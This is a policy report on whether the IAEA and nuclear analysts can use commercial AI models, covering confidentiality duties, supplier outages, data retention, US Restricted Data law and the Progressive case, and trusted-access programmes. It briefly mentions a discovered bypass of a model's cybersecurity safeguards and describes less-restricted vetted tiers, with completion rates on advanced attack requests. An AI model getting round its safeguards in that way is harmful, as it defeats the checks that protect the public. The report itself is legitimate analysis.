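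Developers therefore have little reason to block most procurement research, even when the documents are full of nuclear terms. If they did block it, investigators would have better substitutes than most nuclear analysts have. The small DeepSeek model matched records almost as well as GPT-4o, and Turkish banks already have reason to prefer models they can run themselves, because they must keep their systems in the country. Refusals would matter more for work on long court files in several languages.

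## Whether the IAEA can use commercial AI models

Governments give the IAEA plant drawings, research plans and accounts of their uranium and plutonium on the understanding that outsiders will not see them. An inspector who pasted one of these documents into a commercial chatbot might break that promise, even if the chatbot answered perfectly. Confidentiality and dependence on a supplier may therefore matter more to the agency than a model's refusals to answer.

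### The duty of secrecy

The IAEA's founding Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn in their work. It also forbids them to take instructions from anyone outside the agency.

The agreements that states sign impose further duties. By mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for most of them, requires "every precaution" to protect secrets and bars the agency from passing what it learns to "any State, organization or person". Narrow exceptions allow specific information to go to the Board of Governors, on which 35 member states sit, and to staff who need it for safeguards. An older set of rules, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026)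 reprints, is just as strict. It bars an inspector from sharing a secret even with a colleague unless the director general has authorised that colleague to have it.

The Additional Protocol, which 144 states had in force by mid-2025, gives inspectors more information and access. Its model text, INFCIRC/540, includes provisions on research plans, uranium mines and the buildings on nuclear sites. In return, the agency must maintain a strict system for protecting what it learns. The preamble to Slovenia's protocol, published by Tax-Fin-Lex, mentions commercial, technological and industrial secrets. The Board approved the present system in 1997. Staff classify information by sensitivity, and only those who need a document can open it.

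Some information never reaches the IAEA's offices. A rule of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, allows for cases in which a plant operator's information is not physically handed over. The United States evidently thinks some secrets need more protection than the IAEA's promise of confidentiality.

These texts predate chatbots, so they do not settle whether the agency may send a document to an AI company. On a plain reading, a company is an "organization" and sending it a state's declaration counts as communication. The agency could reply that a contractor bound to secrecy acts on its behalf, as a hired translator would. It already relies on outsiders for some sensitive work, sending its inspectors' samples to a network of 26 laboratories, including some in the United States, Russia and China. But a sample can be sent under a code number, while an inspection report names the country and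 the plant on nearly every page. A good contract might make outside processing lawful, but the agency would struggle to argue that it had taken every precaution if it could have run a suitable model in its own building.

Published material, such as company websites and scientific papers, causes less difficulty, but analysts' questions about it can still be secret. If they suddenly ask a chatbot about one factory in one country, the supplier can guess that the agency is suspicious of it. The agency could reduce this risk by running the same searches on every state, but that would require a great deal of unnecessary processing.

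### How the agency uses AI now

The IAEA mostly uses AI inside its own systems. Its Department of Safeguards has introduced a chatbot based on an offline language model that runs on its own premises. The IAEA says the chatbot is for administrative support, which suggests it does not yet do much analysis of states' nuclear programmes.

Cameras in nuclear plants produce far more images than inspectors can comfortably review, so the IAEA has developed deep-learning software that picks out the ones worth checking. By mid-2025 it had authorised this software at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency reports that the software saves inspectors substantial time but gives no figure. Machine learning also helps analysts collect and rank open-source information, and another system reads paper declarations to reduce typing.

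In January 2025 the department invited 30 outside AI experts to Vienna to discuss next steps. The IAEA's summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, favours starting small, with simple tools for well-defined tasks. For sorting text, it recommends considering older and smaller machine-learning models, which are easier to understand and sometimes perform better. For answering questions about the agency's documents with a language model, it favours retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and the model cites them. Retraining a model on the documents would take more resources and have to be repeated regularly.

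The workshop also set a firm limit on AI, which may help find and sort evidence but cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions (the agency's yearly findings on whether states have kept nuclear material in peaceful use). It did so partly because language models make up plausible answers. Models have improved much since then, and some of the summary's general statements, such as that AI does not reason, are now dated. The limit still makes sense because a government accused of hiding plutonium is entitled to an explanation from people who can defend their judgement.

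In a report on its work in 2024, the IAEA (2025) said it had issued guidelines on generative AI and was developing AI applications for safeguards. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, warns that AI can also produce fake information and altered satellite images. Analysts will have to check where a model's evidence came from, whoever supplies the model.

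Argonne National Laboratory has tested language models on two tasks that involve less confidential material. For one, described in *LLM Generation of Online Courses from a Curated Set of Documents* (2025), staff used secure models to turn safeguards documents into online courses for the NNSA. Many experienced specialists are about to retire, so a quicker way to write courses would be useful. The models produced structured lessons but made terminology mistakes and left gaps, and the paper recommends that experts check every course.

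The other project, *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models*, used models to work out locations from open-source text. This is hard because several towns may share a name, a news report may place a plant only "near the river", and some sources are deliberately misleading. Models sped up the work, but their answers had to be checked against reliable map data. In both projects, the main difficulty was accuracy, which an agency could improve with better documents and more checking.

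Refusals would matter more in the agency's acquisition path analysis. Staff consider the routes by which a state could obtain weapon material, including secret plants, and estimate how long each would take. They class a route as near term if it would take two years or less, medium term if two to five, and long term if more than five. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped define an imaginary secret plant, with standard times for processing one significant quantity. By mid-2025 the agency had used its current method to plan inspections in 45 states.

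A commercial filter could easily mistake such questions for planning by a weapons programme. But the agency would be unwise to put them to a commercial model, because the answers show which routes it considers most likely and how closely it watches them. It keeps its more highly classified information on a network with no internet connection, so staff cannot reach ChatGPT or Claude from that network.

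### Two interruptions in June 2026

An international body also has to consider whether it could lose access to a commercial model at short notice. On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released, a US order barred foreign nationals from using them, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not explain the security concern in detail. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

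Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the controls followed Amazon researchers' discovery of a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The cause was unrelated to nuclear weapons or to most of the customers affected. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company trained a new classifier to block the technique, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's note, describes the government's action as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

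Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access for its international partners. The IAEA, which is based in Vienna and has an international staff, would have had to wait longer.

OpenAI faced a similar problem that month. Two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first request of its kind before a launch. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) uses softer wording, saying that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. It also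 objects to making such a process permanent, partly because the process kept the best tools from "global partners".

The general release followed on 9 July, after more government testing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that OpenAI had needed anyone's approval, saying that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" and that an executive order of 2 June ruled out compulsory licensing. That may be correct in law, but it would have made little difference to a foreign customer waiting for the model whether the government had issued an order or a request that the company felt it had to accept.

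IAEA staff could have kept using the previous model during the GPT-5.6 event, but any work that depended on Fable 5 would have stopped overnight. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a careful user could have switched, but results from different models are not always comparable. A service interrupted for about 19 days is available for only 95 per cent of the year. The agency puts the reliability of its cameras, electronic seals and monitoring systems above 99.9 per cent, although it counts failures per use rather than lost days.

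An outage of a few weeks would do little harm to someone writing training courses, but it would be more serious during a crisis, when inspectors need answers quickly and the supplier's government may be a party to the dispute. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement between Anthropic and the administration as a fragile truce, so the IAEA could not assume that June's events would not be repeated.

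### What the supplier keeps

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began storing customers' prompts and the model's answers for at least 30 days. The original rule, in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, applied on every cloud platform and had no exemptions. The company reasoned that a skilled attacker can split a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests, sometimes across several accounts, and that it could not detect this pattern if it deleted each exchange immediately.

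Anthropic could keep data longer than 30 days if the law required it or if the company opened a safety investigation. The IAEA's questions about secret enrichment are among those most likely to look suspicious, so Anthropic might keep the agency's most sensitive conversations the longest.

Banks and other regulated businesses also disliked the rule, and in September Anthropic offered an alternative. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which a customer can keep the stored data in its own cloud account and control the encryption keys. Anthropic's software still scans the data for misuse but sends warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no data retention. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention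 Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, OpenAI announced a comparable system the month before.

This was an improvement, but the 30-day rule remained the default in November, when Anthropic's *Covered Models* also listed the newer Fable 5.2. Anthropic can withdraw the temporary exemption, which was due to run on Amazon's cloud only until 31 December 2026, according to AWS. The customer's own cloud account would also normally be with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all American companies.

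Control over storage does not prevent exposure during use. The model has to process a readable version of the document on someone's computers, and during that time the agency depends on the supplier's honesty and security. The privileges and immunities provided for in the IAEA's Statute help protect the agency's own files from governments, but it is less clear how well they would protect a copy on a company's server if an American court ordered the company to produce it.

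### How an inspected state might react

States have complained about far smaller disclosures. In October 2021 Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, objected to how much detail the IAEA's own reports contained. He cited the secrecy clause in the IAEA Statute and linked the disclosures to psychological warfare, according to Iran's state news agency (IRNA, 2021). The IAEA had sent those reports to its member governments through its normal procedures. Iran would have a much stronger case if inspectors sent its declarations to a US company, particularly since the United States has bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

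Anthropic's promises to the US government would strengthen that case. To settle the June dispute, the company agreed to tell the government about significant patterns of misuse and to share its threat reports before publication. This doesn't mean it would pass on an inspector's questions, but an inspected state would have to trust, with no way to check, that a false alarm about nuclear content never became one of those reports.

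A state might also question the advice itself. The NNSA helped write the list of warning signs for Claude, so American officials have some influence over which nuclear questions the model answers. That is not an instruction to IAEA staff, but a government under investigation could say that its rival had decided what inspectors could find out. It might also point to the British export-control study, in which a partner university's nationality affected the models' answers. The agency says its methods differentiate between states without discriminating, which would be hard to defend if a model treated similar evidence differently depending on the country.

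The IAEA has, however, always relied partly on its members' technology. In mid-2025, support programmes from 23 states and the European Commission were working on 281 tasks for it, and the United States had recently given it a system that measures uranium cylinders at enrichment plants. Russia, China and other states friendly to Iran have long known about such help. But the agency can test a donated instrument before installing it, and the donor cannot normally switch it off from abroad. A commercial model runs on the supplier's computers and can change from one week to the next. Inspected states could therefore reasonably object to an American AI model even if they accept American measuring equipment.

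### Four ways to run a model

The agency could buy a commercial service, use a government-hosted cloud, run an open-weight model on its own computers, or build small models for particular tasks.

| Option | Confidentiality | Capability | Cost | Acceptability to inspected states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service | Poor for states' data, adequate for much public material | The best available | Low price per document | Low for anything confidential |
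| Government-hosted cloud | Good against outsiders, but the host may have access | Potentially close to the best | High unless the host pays | Low if the host is a rival |
| Open-weight model run locally | Good if the network is secure | Good for most reading and translation, weaker on the hardest tasks | Servers and specialist staff | Fairly high, depending on the model's origin |
| Purpose-built small model | Good if the network is secure | Good at one task | Modest computing, but much labelling and testing | High |

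The price of a commercial model would hardly affect the choice. In September 2026 Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, according to Axios. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Suppose the agency wanted summaries of 100,000 public documents, each 10,000 tokens long, and each summary took 500 tokens. The bill would be

1,000 × $10 + 50 × $50 = $12,500

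The same job would cost $6,500 on the strongest GPT-5.6 model at its launch price and $1,300 on the cheapest. Hidden reasoning would raise these costs, but they would still be tiny next to the IAEA's regular budget for 2026, which *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* puts at €442.1 million.

To use local models, the agency would have to buy and replace servers, protect them and employ people who understand them, and its 2026 budget did not grow even in cash terms. Computing equipment and resources were among the limits on safeguards AI listed at the January workshop. But the agency already looks after about 55,600 pieces of safeguards equipment and software that cost more than €259 million. A few AI servers would be a modest addition, though finding skilled staff on an international civil servant's pay might be difficult.

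A government-hosted cloud is safer than a commercial one for an American laboratory, but it could be worse for the IAEA. The rules forbid the agency from passing confidential information to any state, including one that hosts its cloud. Few inspected governments would be satisfied with a promise that American, Russian or Chinese officials would not look at the information. Another international organisation would be a more acceptable host. The agency already has a backup site for its Tokyo office's computers at the United Nations University, which is some precedent for sharing premises within the UN system, although a backup site is much simpler than a shared AI service.

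An open-weight model would avoid most of these problems, since no supplier would see the documents or be able to withdraw the model. Staff could also test the model for refusals before choosing it and adjust it if it declined legitimate safeguards questions. The loss of capability would probably be small for matching names or translating declarations, but it could be considerable in a long investigation that combines hundreds of documents.

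Governments might still argue over the model's country of origin. Some of the best-known open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Kimi, are Chinese, and American officials might object to an inspectorate using one, even offline. Iran or Russia might likewise object to an American model. Publishing the tests and letting member states run them on the same model would address some of these objections. The agency could also run important tasks on two models from different countries and have an analyst examine every case in which their answers differ.

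Small purpose-built models are the easiest to defend because staff can compare their results with a known answer. If software misses that a cask has moved, an inspector can see the mistake in the images. But such models need a good supply of labelled examples, and each does only one job, so a model trained on camera images from Canadian reactors cannot summarise a Russian procurement file.

The agency could reasonably use commercial models for training courses and public documents, where an outage or refusal would be an inconvenience, and keep states' declarations and inspection plans on its own machines. Tasks that combine public and confidential material are harder to handle. An analyst may start with a public scientific paper and then want to compare it with a confidential declaration, at which point the whole task should move to the internal system. Staff under time pressure will be tempted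 to finish in the better commercial model, so the internal model has to be good enough that they rarely want to.

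## Secrecy law and the Progressive case as precedents

The IAEA's duty of secrecy covers what states tell it in confidence. American law goes further, because it can treat information as secret even if a private person worked it out alone in a library. If an AI model worked out such information, the law might apply to the company that runs it, which gives developers a legal reason to be cautious about answering nuclear questions.

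### Restricted Data

Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a year after the public learned that the atomic bomb existed. The category covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", together with data on producing fissionable material and using it to generate power. The first draft of the Act would have controlled only technical information and left basic science free. According to *Security Classification of Information*, Arvin Quist's history of American secrecy rules, Congress moved towards strict control of both because the two were hard to separate and because of news of Soviet spying.

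The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the 1946 law, largely because American companies wanted to build power reactors and President Eisenhower wanted to share peaceful technology with friendly countries. It kept almost the same definition of Restricted Data but added weapon design.

Most government secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them. Restricted Data is called "born secret" because anything that fits its definition belongs to the category from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, without any such decision. The Atomic Energy Act forbids passing this information to people who lack authorisation but doesn't forbid working it out, so a researcher without a clearance could in theory produce a document that he has no right to keep.

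Read literally, the definition covers an analyst's breakout estimate, because the estimate is data about the production of weapon material. Quist infers from the Act's wording that the definition also covers foreign countries' programmes. Analysts can publish such estimates largely because the government has declassified much of the underlying science.

The 1946 Act allowed declassification only if publication would not adversely affect the country's defence. The 1954 Act requires only that publication pose no "undue risk", a looser test that leaves more room for judgement, and the U.S. Code still requires a continuous review of what officials can release. Some information on the military use of weapons moves to a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. Congress has also become more careful about accidental releases, and the U.S. Code's *Review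 of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025) requires the Energy Department to check documents containing other national security information for Restricted Data before releasing them.

New information is harder to deal with because nobody can have declassified it in advance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition counts as classified until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification rules on it. The director can classify a new finding in a subject that the department has already declassified, unless the finding has spread widely in the open literature. An AI model that combines declassified facts into something new could produce information covered by these rules.

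According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Can information generated by private entities*, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information, and must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a method of enriching uranium with lasers.

This rule fits awkwardly with the born-secret doctrine. Quist argues that the Act lets officials declassify Restricted Data but not decide that information is Restricted Data. On that view, the Secretary's signature only confirms a status the information already had. Private researchers would prefer to read the rule as leaving their work unrestricted until the Secretary signs. For an AI developer, the choice of reading determines whether an answer can be illegal as soon as the model writes it or only after the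 Secretary signs.

### The case against *The Progressive*

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, was preparing to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had collected public information and interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees. He believed that citizens needed such knowledge to form opinions about nuclear weapons.

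On 27 February one of the magazine's editors sent the article to the Energy Department and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They replied that a significant part of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine's lawyer answered that it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on 8 March and the next day obtained a temporary order against publication.

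Judge Robert Warren heard *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on 26 March and tried to avoid deciding it. He proposed that two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge mediate the dispute over the passages. The Federation of American Scientists had urged a settlement, partly because it expected similar conflicts over other technologies, such as genetic engineering. The editors refused mediation, and their lawyer said their right to press freedom was not negotiable, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) in the New Zealand newspaper Press. Warren then issued a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply until a full trial.

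The magazine's main defence was that the information was already public. The government conceded that some of it was, but argued that the danger lay in ideas that nobody had previously explained together. Warren agreed. He also found no public source for some of the article's concepts, and the physicist Hans Bethe had told him the same in a sworn statement. Warren gave weight to Morland's skill in recognising which facts mattered, asking the right questions and guessing well. He compared it to that of the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had used a magazine photograph to calculate the power of the first nuclear explosion.

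Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in building a hydrogen bomb. To show how much time a dead end can waste, he cited French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked a basic feature of the chain reaction, an error that nobody noticed for about a year. He did not think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb at home, because that takes a large industry and many skilled people.

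American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance. The Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 that a government might stop a newspaper from printing troop movements in wartime, and Warren thought the article comparable. In 1971 it had refused to block publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren said that case was different because the papers described past events, the government had given no convincing security reason, and no specific law prohibited their publication, whereas the Atomic Energy Act prohibited publication of the article.

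His decision finally rested on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced the magazine, someone could correct the mistake later, but if he wrongly allowed publication, the result might be nuclear war. In symbols, he would restrain publication if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the article contributes to a catastrophe, H is the harm that would follow and C is the cost of silence. If H is the destruction of a country, even a minute p is enough, and the argument would justify suppressing almost any technical writing about nuclear weapons. It therefore depends on a further finding that the particular text adds something important. Warren made that finding, but people who use the same argument for blocking chatbot answers often leave it out.

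The order lasted about six months. In September another Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much the same information as Morland's article, and the government dropped the case. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October, and *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that dismissal. *The Progressive* published the article in November.

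### What the case settled

In the encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, Parker (2009) treats Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent for later decisions on classification. In Princeton CITP's article on AI and the Act, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson note that the opinion isn't binding, but they also use the case as their main guide to what a court might do. The two views are compatible because a trial judge's ruling may persuade other judges even though they don't have to follow it.

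The ruling was also provisional, because a preliminary injunction required Warren to find only that the government would probably win. The case left open whether the Constitution lets the government ban publication of nuclear information that a citizen has worked out for himself, and whether Morland would have committed a crime by publishing. Quist found no other lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party who had refused to comply.

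Even legal scholars who want tighter control of AI see limits to what the Progressive case permits. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) support, in principle, classifying dangerous AI research on the model of the Atomic Energy Act. But they expect courts to presume such a scheme unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Warren thought a description of the hydrogen bomb met that standard. It is hard to imagine a breakout estimate meeting it, since officials publish such estimates themselves.

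### Whether a model's inference can be Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson think there is a "high chance" that the Act would apply to nuclear information a model had synthesised from public sources. Morland's article was also a synthesis, and the doctrine makes no exception for people who never saw a secret, so it would be odd if a company could avoid the law by having a model do the synthesis.

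The narrower reading starts from Warren's factual finding that the article was more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in the public literature. An AI answer that repeats a textbook or converts Iran's published enriched uranium stock into significant quantities would not fit that description. On this reading, a court would ask what the answer adds to the open literature, much as safety researchers do when they measure uplift. Calculations on the published warhead models used in verification research would be fairly safe legally.

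The narrower reading is more convincing for the ordinary work of nuclear analysts, because the broad one would make their publications illegal too. But Zhang and Henderson are probably right about the rare answer that contains a real discovery.

The question of accuracy complicates both readings. Warren observed that public sources suggested several possible designs for a hydrogen bomb, but none correctly described the American one. A model asked the same question a hundred times might also give several different answers, and neither the user nor the developer would know which was right. If the government sued over one of them, the suit would help show everyone which it was. The suit against *The Progressive* had the same drawback, because it revealed that Morland had got something important right.

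Wide use of AI also weakens Warren's point about skill. He could treat Morland's synthesis as unusual because few people had the patience and knowledge to produce it. If any subscriber can get a similar synthesis in a minute, the result is harder to call secret, but it is no less dangerous. Zhang and Henderson wonder whether governments should then rely less on restricting information and more on later obstacles to building a weapon.

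### Who communicates, and what they must know

The Act punishes people and organisations, and a model is neither. Mark and Scher likewise expect courts to protect text that people create with a model as those people's speech, but not to give the model its own speech rights. The communicator must therefore be a person or organisation, and which one depends on how the user gets access to the model.

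| Situation | Likely communicator | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A company's model answers a customer | The company | Whether it had reason to expect harm from the answer |
| The customer publishes the answer | The customer, and perhaps the company | Whether the customer could tell that it was sensitive |
| A user runs an open-weight model at home | The developer, when it released the parameters | Whether the parameters themselves contain the information |

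Zhang and Henderson suggest that the parameters of an open-weight model might be born secret if people could extract nuclear secrets from them. With a closed model, perhaps only the answers would be born secret, because the company can filter them. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its parameters. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, a 1990s case in which a mathematician challenged licensing rules for encryption software. That case also ended without a Supreme Court ruling, so the law on software is almost as unsettled as the law on born secrets.

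A person is criminally liable only if they intend to injure the United States or have "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to injure it or, under one provision, to give a foreign country an advantage. A developer that tries to block weapons questions has no such intent, but the "reason to believe" standard is more worrying. Zhang and Henderson point out that Warren seemed to infer reason to believe from the harmfulness of the article, without examining the editors' state of mind. A court could do the same to an AI company, especially one that had publicly warned that its models might help people build nuclear weapons.

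Officials had told The Progressive's editors by telephone and in person that a particular text would harm the country, and the editors still meant to publish it. An AI company, by contrast, normally knows nothing about a particular answer until after the user has read it. A general warning about future models is weak evidence that the company expected harm from one reply. If courts treated it as strong evidence, companies would have a reason to stop publishing warnings. Liability would be easier to justify if officials had shown the company a dangerous answer and the company had left the model unchanged.

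An injunction would also be harder to apply to a chatbot than to a magazine. The Act lets the government seek one against a person who is about to break the law, which suited a magazine that was about to print an article. A chatbot has no draft for a judge to read, so the court would have to order the company to add a filter or withdraw the model. Either order would also affect millions of harmless conversations.

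### How a developer could know

A developer without access to classified information can't check its model's answers against that information. The Department of Energy's *RD FRD Subject Area Indicators* (2021) is a public list of subjects that may signal classified nuclear information. Its headings include the design of weapons and the production of nuclear materials, so a company can use it to see where to be careful. A filter built on such broad headings would flag inspectors and academics along with everyone else. The list of warning signs that the NNSA gave Anthropic is presumably more precise, but it is not public.

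The company could ask the government about particular answers, as *The Progressive* did. That would be reasonable for a few test results before a model's release, but it would not work for daily traffic, because only two officials can decide to classify private information and they cannot delegate that decision. A company might also hesitate to ask if the government could respond by suing.

Zhang and Henderson recommend that the government publish thresholds for when a model raises questions under the Act and create a clear process for evaluating models. They add that private conversations with officials may be enough for a few large companies but not for smaller ones. The process would help analysts most if it also included a list of questions that are safe to answer, so that cautious companies did not block those too.

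### Rules on helping foreigners

Even if a developer were sure that its answers contained no Restricted Data, it would have to consider who received them. The Atomic Energy Act forbids Americans to take part in producing plutonium or enriched uranium abroad without permission from the Secretary of Energy. The federal regulations that set out the details, known as Part 810, cover unclassified technology and technical assistance as well as work on site.

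Part 810 permits exports of most civil reactor technology to listed countries, including Canada, Japan and the members of the European Union, without individual approval. Exports to countries such as China, India and Russia need case-by-case approval. Enrichment and reprocessing technology needs individual approval for every destination. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, although permanent residents are exempt.

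Published information and the results of fundamental research fall outside the rules. A trusted-access tier limited to calculating with published formulas, summarising inspection reports or tracing shipping records could therefore admit foreign researchers without much difficulty. If the model offered help with enrichment equipment that went beyond published information, the company would have to apply for permission, which can take many months, and check every user's citizenship, which Anthropic could not do in real time in June 2026.

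Part 810 is less clear on new inferences from published facts. A company might argue that an answer available to any customer is public. That argument is weaker for a vetted tier, whose answers the company has deliberately kept from the public. Restricting access for security could therefore make it harder to share the same answers with a Brazilian or Indian academic. The safest design would limit the tier to analysis of published material, which would exclude little that independent analysts need.

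IAEA staff are in a somewhat better position. Part 810 has a general permission for work by the agency's full-time employees, though it seems to be meant for American specialists. A company would want written confirmation before relying on it to supply an AI model. None of these permissions covers Restricted Data, which the United States can share with other countries only under special agreements.

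In Britain, by contrast, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes it an offence to pass on information about nuclear plants without official consent only if the person knows what the information describes. The Act also exempts information that is already lawfully public. A 2001 law made it an offence to disclose information that might endanger the security of nuclear sites or material, if the person intends to endanger that security or is reckless about doing so. It also allowed ministers to prohibit disclosures about uranium enrichment.

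An open-source analyst who repeats published facts about a reactor has a clearer defence in Britain than under the American definition, which has no general exception for public information. A developer whose model unexpectedly described a real plant could also argue in Britain that it did not know. British law is not necessarily more lenient overall, because the power over enrichment is broad and a company that ignored repeated warnings might well be reckless. But British law ties most offences to what a person knew or intended, which suits AI models better than a doctrine that treats information as secret before anyone has read it.

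### Requests instead of court orders

Most American restraint on nuclear information has never gone to court, because scientists, publishers and companies have usually agreed to it. *The Progressive* was unusual because it refused. In 1940 physicists in the United States agreed among themselves to hold back papers on fission. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists concluded from a faulty measurement that it would not, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. In 1950 *Scientific American* destroyed 3,000 printed copies after the government asked it to cut several sentences from an article by Bethe. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on centrifuges when officials asked them to.

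The most recent request came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. The agency wanted any further work to go through a small team in close contact with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography.

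Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI replied on 5 December with a joint statement. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they repeated a warning that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

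Accounts differ on what the companies did. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, Anthropic as early as October. They also said that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive work and an early look at important findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

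The request resembles the nuclear cases because companies limited what they shared even though no court had ordered them to. It could also affect honest users in the same way, because a filter meant to stop attacks on cryptography may block a researcher testing whether a system is secure. If the government adopted clearances for nuclear questions, it would shut out most independent analysts and nearly all foreign ones.

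The analogy is weaker on the value of secrecy. Companies can replace vulnerable cryptography, and OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish doing so in their own systems in the first half of 2027. Keeping a weakness secret protects people only until it is fixed, and telling them about it helps them prepare. A weapon design can't be fixed in this way, so the case for keeping it secret indefinitely is stronger, and there is no natural date for lifting the restriction. But most nuclear analysts ask about published facts rather than new discoveries, so neither argument for secrecy applies to much of their work.

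Nuclear officials can also point to a statute with criminal penalties, while the government's attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s failed. Even so, a request about cryptography would not be easy to refuse. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* explains that Anthropic could in theory have ignored another White House request in 2026, but that doing so risked damaging an already poor relationship with the government. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called the result an "informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

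If an agency privately asked an AI company to restrict its model's answers on nuclear topics, the request would be faster than a lawsuit and would not advertise which information was dangerous. It would also give analysts less protection than *The Progressive* had. The magazine received a written judgment, outside groups submitted arguments, and an appeal was under way when the government dropped the case. An analyst whose question the model declined because of a private understanding would have none of these protections.

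## What trusted-access programmes in cybersecurity and biology have shown

Security researchers and some biologists can apply to OpenAI and Anthropic for vetted access to a less restricted model. As of early December 2026, neither company lists a programme for nuclear work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access*, a sign-up page for its least restricted models, mentions only cybersecurity and life sciences, and OpenAI's published tiers cover the same two fields. A nuclear analyst therefore has nowhere to apply for an exception if a private understanding between a company and an agency stops a model from answering their questions.

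Approval in one field does not extend to another. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program changes only the cyber safeguards, so the IAEA's computer-security staff could get permission to analyse malware and still have a question about enrichment blocked.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic releases the same model under two names, Mythos and Fable. Liu writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that the two versions are identical except that Mythos has more permissive safeguards for vetted users. Suppose a security engineer wants to prove that attackers could exploit a flaw in her company's software. If she asks Fable, a classifier may treat the request as dual-use and block it. If she asks Mythos from an approved account, the classifier allows more and the model answers. The biology filter still applies if she asks Mythos about a toxin.

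OpenAI also trains separate models for some vetted users. Its cyber programme, now called Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. At launch, Daybreak Blue removed the filters that screen requests to the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while Daybreak Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the two tiers on advanced requests, such as getting past a login system or chaining several flaws into one attack.

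| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
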